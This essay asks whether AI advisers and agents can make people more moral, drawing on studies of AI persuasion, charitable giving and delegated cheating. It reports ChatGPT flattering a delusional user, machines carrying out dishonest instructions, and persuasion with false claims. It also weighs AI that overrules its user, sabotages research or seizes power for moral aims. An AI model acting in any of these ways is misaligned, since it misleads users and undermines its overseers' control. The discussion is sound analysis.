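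A selfish person can use excellent advice for selfish ends. Suppose every AI adviser agreed, correctly, that people should give away a tenth of their income. Someone who asks his adviser only how to find a cheaper hotel might never hear this, and the advice he does get would just improve his holiday.

Companies have reason to build AI advisers that tell users they are right, because people like to hear it. MacAskill recalls a version of ChatGPT that would congratulate a user on his insight when he wrote that the FBI was talking to him through his television. He thinks companies will probably fix such glaring failures. He is more concerned that AI systems will keep subtly reinforcing their users' political biases and ethical views, or encouraging them to do things they shouldn't.

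People may not want flattery as much as this suggests. When OpenAI withdrew its model GPT-4o, many users were upset, and some commentators concluded that they missed being flattered. MacAskill read many of the complaints and thought most of these users missed something that behaved like a friend. A friend can disagree with you, so a company might be able to sell an honest companion.

Flattery is especially dangerous for someone who is already looking for an excuse. When Carla starts to talk herself out of her gift, a flattering adviser would agree and could add arguments she hadn't thought of, for example that she will give more over her lifetime if she is rested. Billionaires can already pay for such arguments, but AI could supply them to everyone else almost for free.

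### Persuading people to give

AI can also influence people who haven't gone looking for advice. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments involving 6,923 people. The paper cites an earlier study by Landes, Francis and Everett, "People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly", in which AI changed people's moral stance. Changing people's stance is not the same as changing their behavior, but the fourth of the 2026 experiments measured what people did with money.

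The first three experiments measured opinions about British policies. People rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged typed messages with a human or an AI for about 14 minutes, and then rated it again. Compared with a chat about a neutral topic, AI moved ratings about 13 points more, ordinary people 4.7 points more, and elite debaters 8.3 points more. The debaters, who included four world champions, moved ratings less than AI did even though they had chosen the policies and spent about eight paid hours preparing.

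AI seems to have won mainly by writing more. The debaters' messages averaged 54 words and took a minute and a half to write, while the AI's averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once. When the researchers limited the AI to human message length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it.

For the experiment on donations, the researchers recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. They paid the canvassers £140 an hour, with prizes of up to £1,000 for the best. The researchers told the AI, Claude Opus 4.6, to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves. After a conversation of about ten minutes, each participant could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Participants weren't told whether they had been talking to a person or a machine.

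| Effect, compared with a neutral chat | Human persuaders | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average gift out of £1, straight afterwards | +6.6p | +21.3p |
| Average gift out of a new £1, about 4.5 months later | not detectable | not detectable |
| Opinion of a policy, straight afterwards | +7.3 points | +12.9 points |
| Opinion of a policy, 5 to 10 months later | not detectable | +1.9 points |

AI raised about three times as much extra money as the canvassers. That ratio is rough, because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere between 1.5p and 11.6p, but AI's lead of 14.7p is much larger than chance would explain. About 6 more people in every 100 gave something after talking to AI than after talking to a canvasser. Donors who had talked to AI also gave about 13p more on average.

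The sums were tiny, and participants gave from a bonus they had only just received. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that large or regular donations might be different. Someone who will give away 21p of unexpected money may be no more willing than before to give up a holiday. The researchers also tested only typed conversation, and people may be more persuasive face to face.

### Whether the donors had a new motive

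Some participants may have given more without gaining a new moral motive. Suppose a woman already cares about children in danger but assumes that a few pence can't help them. Once the AI tells her what a small donation pays for, her existing concern is enough to make her give. This would support Harris's side of the argument, since better information changed what she did, but such information would not move someone who already knew the facts and didn't care.

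Participants' own ratings can't show what moved them, because people who have just been convinced may rate everything about the conversation highly. Participants rated AI above the canvassers on all 14 items the researchers asked about, which covered emotion, regret and commitment as well as information. They even found AI more empathetic.

If the conversations had created a lasting motive, it should have shown up when the researchers offered participants another £1 several months later. They found no detectable effect from either the AI or the canvassers. A small effect is still possible, since AI's lead could have been as large as 5p, a third of what it was at first. Some participants may also have felt that they had already done their share. But the result doesn't support the idea that a ten-minute conversation with a persuasive AI makes people permanently more generous.

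A fundraiser may not need the donor's motive to last. An AI could ask for a standing order at the end of the conversation, while the donor still wants to give, and the donations might then continue through inertia. Participants thought AI had done more to help them form a specific plan, which was one of the largest differences in the ratings. AI could also repeat the conversation every few months. Hackenburg and colleagues don't know whether repetition would sustain the effect, and people might come to avoid an AI that kept asking them for money.

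These results are also hard to apply to advisers for a more general reason. The participants had signed up for a paid study, and the researchers chose who talked to them and what about. In ordinary life, people choose their own advisers and can end the conversation. AI was especially good at persuading opponents, 48% of whom came to support a policy they had initially opposed. But opponents who choose an adviser because it agrees with them won't have that kind of conversation.

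The same ability works for bad causes. Hackenburg and colleagues cite experiments in which AI talked people out of conspiracy theories, and others in which it talked people into them. In their own studies, false claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants were hardly more likely to suspect dishonesty when a persuader made more false claims. AI could therefore strengthen a whole society's motivation to act on a mistake. Cheap persuasion could help a small charity compete with a large one, but also favour whoever has the best systems, or the companies that decide which positions their systems will argue for.

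### Letting a machine do the cheating

People can also hand over the task itself. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) asked people to instruct a machine to do a task in which cheating paid. People requested more cheating when they could train the machine on examples or give it a broad goal than when they had to spell out the cheating.

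Suppose a man has an AI prepare his tax return. If he dictates each step, he has to tell it to leave out some of his income. If he trains it on old returns, he can pick ones that left income out and let it copy them. If he sets a goal, he can tell it to keep his tax bill as low as possible. He might get much the same return each way, but only the first way requires him to give an order he knows is dishonest.

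This resembles wilful ignorance, because the man avoids facing what he is doing. *Experimental evidence that delegating to intelligent machines can increase dishonest behaviour*, another version of the paper, reports that the effects appeared whether people chose to use a machine or had to, so the explanation can't be just that dishonest people like to delegate. Something about the vaguer instructions seems to have made cheating easier to ask for.

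The researchers also compared machines with human agents. Machines were far more likely to carry out fully dishonest instructions, though people didn't always ask machines to cheat more than they asked humans to. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* also warns that machines are often more likely than people to follow such instructions. Explicit prohibitions written for the particular task reduced the machines' cheating but usually didn't stop it.

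A man who wants to evade tax today may need an accountant's help. Some accountants refuse, so their consciences can stop him when his own is too weak to. If AI agents do this work and comply with such requests, people's behavior will depend more on their own motives than it does now.

### An agent that holds you to your word

An obedient AI agent could also help Carla. In January she could tell it to give £3,000 to charity on 1 December. People already commit themselves in advance with standing orders, but an agent could also compare charities all year, and if Carla lost her job in November, it could work out that she would want to keep the money.

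If the agent always follows Carla's latest instruction, she can change her mind and cancel the gift in December, and the agent will have achieved nothing. If it can refuse, it has to decide whether she has given in to temptation or has a good reason to change her plan. If Holton is right, it can't decide that without judging what she ought to do. She might reasonably object if an agent she pays for overrules her.

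Giving an AI agent a broad goal can let a person avoid noticing that it cheats, as when a man tells it to minimise his taxes. Broad goals could also help people do what is right. A woman with a weak desire to do whatever is right could tell an agent to spend a tenth of her income on whatever would do the most good, and she would never have to care about farmed fish in particular, or even hear about them. But she would have to leave the agent alone if she found out where the money was going, and many people refuse to follow even their idealised selves.

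Someone must also want to give the instruction. Anna, who is indifferent to her duty, has no reason to give it, and Ben would tell the agent to book the holiday. The experiments on cheating don't show how many people would use an agent to hold themselves to a higher standard, because participants stood to gain from cheating.

Persson and Savulescu imagine a God Machine that would monitor every human mind without anyone's permission. If someone were about to commit murder, torture or rape, it would change his mind without his noticing. They don't count this as moral enhancement, since it would leave his motives as bad as before. Harris calls the idea horrific and compares it to selling oneself into slavery. Persson and Savulescu reply that people would keep nearly all their freedom, and that the freedom to torture a child is worth very little compared with the harm to the child.

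Carla's agent is much easier to defend than the God Machine, because she chose it and it controls only £3,000. It also achieves much less, because an agent that people adopt voluntarily does nothing about those who have no wish to be good, whom the God Machine would restrain.

### AI systems that care a little about everyone else

In 1991, the leaders of a coup in the Soviet Union ordered special forces to storm the building where Boris Yeltsin and the democratic opposition were sheltering. The commanders refused, and the coup collapsed. MacAskill and Davidson (2026) use this case in *The importance of AI character* to argue that how AI systems are disposed to behave matters a great deal. If AI systems had replaced those commanders, the outcome would have depended on whether anyone had built them to refuse.

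Refusing is only part of what good people do. Forethought's *AI should be a good citizen, not just a good assistant*, also by MacAskill and Davidson, recommends giving AI "proactive prosocial drives". These are dispositions to help people other than the user without being asked, even when that makes the AI slightly less helpful to the user. One of their human examples is a financial adviser who mentions that a client could leave money to charity in her will, and explains the tax consequences. The client is free to ignore the suggestion, but if she already cares a little about a charity and had never thought of including it, she might leave it thousands of pounds as a result.

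Small nudges could add up across hundreds of millions of conversations. MacAskill and Davidson point out that people often come to an AI without knowing exactly what they want. Someone who asks how to vote may have only weak opinions and be happy with many kinds of answer. If an AI encourages her to think about her values first, she may be mildly annoyed, but she probably won't switch to another product.

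Competition limits how much a company can make its AI push back on users. If users prefer an AI that does what they ask and praises them, companies that build one will gain customers. MacAskill and Davidson accept that this is a strong objection, and that someone determined to seize power unethically will typically ignore an AI's protests or tell it to behave differently. They reply that only a few companies are likely to lead the industry, so those companies will have some choice. They add that rare events such as attempted coups have little effect on sales, so competition won't determine how an AI behaves in them.

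Rob Wiblin, who interviewed MacAskill for 80,000 Hours, said that the idea of an AI with plans for their moral improvement gives many people the creeps, especially if people with a very different philosophy chose what it would encourage. MacAskill would like AI to help users reach conclusions they would endorse after thinking more, rather than tell them that a particular moral theory is true. Hackenburg's results make this harder to rely on, since a system that can shift opinions by 13 points in 15 minutes could change people's views a lot while appearing only to help them reflect.

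AI systems with moral aims might also seize power to achieve them. To reduce this risk, MacAskill and Davidson would train AI systems to have virtues and follow simple rules, such as "flag large risks", rather than pursue goals like human flourishing. These virtues and rules would rank below rules against deceiving people or escaping human control. They admit that such limits would lose some of the benefits, because an AI that follows simple rules may do less good in a situation nobody foresaw.

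Prosocial drives could also make dangerous behaviour harder to recognise. If engineers built an AI purely to follow instructions and caught it sabotaging their research, they would know something had gone wrong. An AI with prosocial drives might have sabotaged the research because it thought the results would hurt people. MacAskill and Davidson therefore suggest leaving prosocial drives out of some of the systems that companies use internally to build later AI, and including them in those the public uses.

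A purely obedient AI might not be safer, though. Language models learn from text by and about people, nearly all of whom have goals, so a model without goals might pick some up at random. MacAskill also worries that a model trained to obey every order could take on the character of a person who would do that, and he thinks such a person would be a psychopath. He thinks experiments should settle the question.

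The remaining objection is that a handful of companies would choose the moral dispositions of advisers used all over the world. The companies might favour their own politics, or steer public opinion about how to regulate AI. MacAskill and Davidson propose that companies publish the drives they train into their AIs and include only uncontroversial ones, which would rule out nudging people either way on abortion. Publication would help journalists and regulators catch abuses. It might help users less, since Hackenburg and colleagues cite evidence that labelling messages as AI-generated does not make them less persuasive.

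Giving AI only uncontroversial drives sensibly limits companies' power, but it also means that AI will mostly encourage people to act on what their society already believes. That could help Carla, whose whole country agrees with her about the £3,000, but it would do little for anyone whose interests most people overlook. In 1773, an adviser built on this principle might have encouraged Patrick Henry to treat his slaves leniently, as he already meant to, and left him to decide whether to free them.
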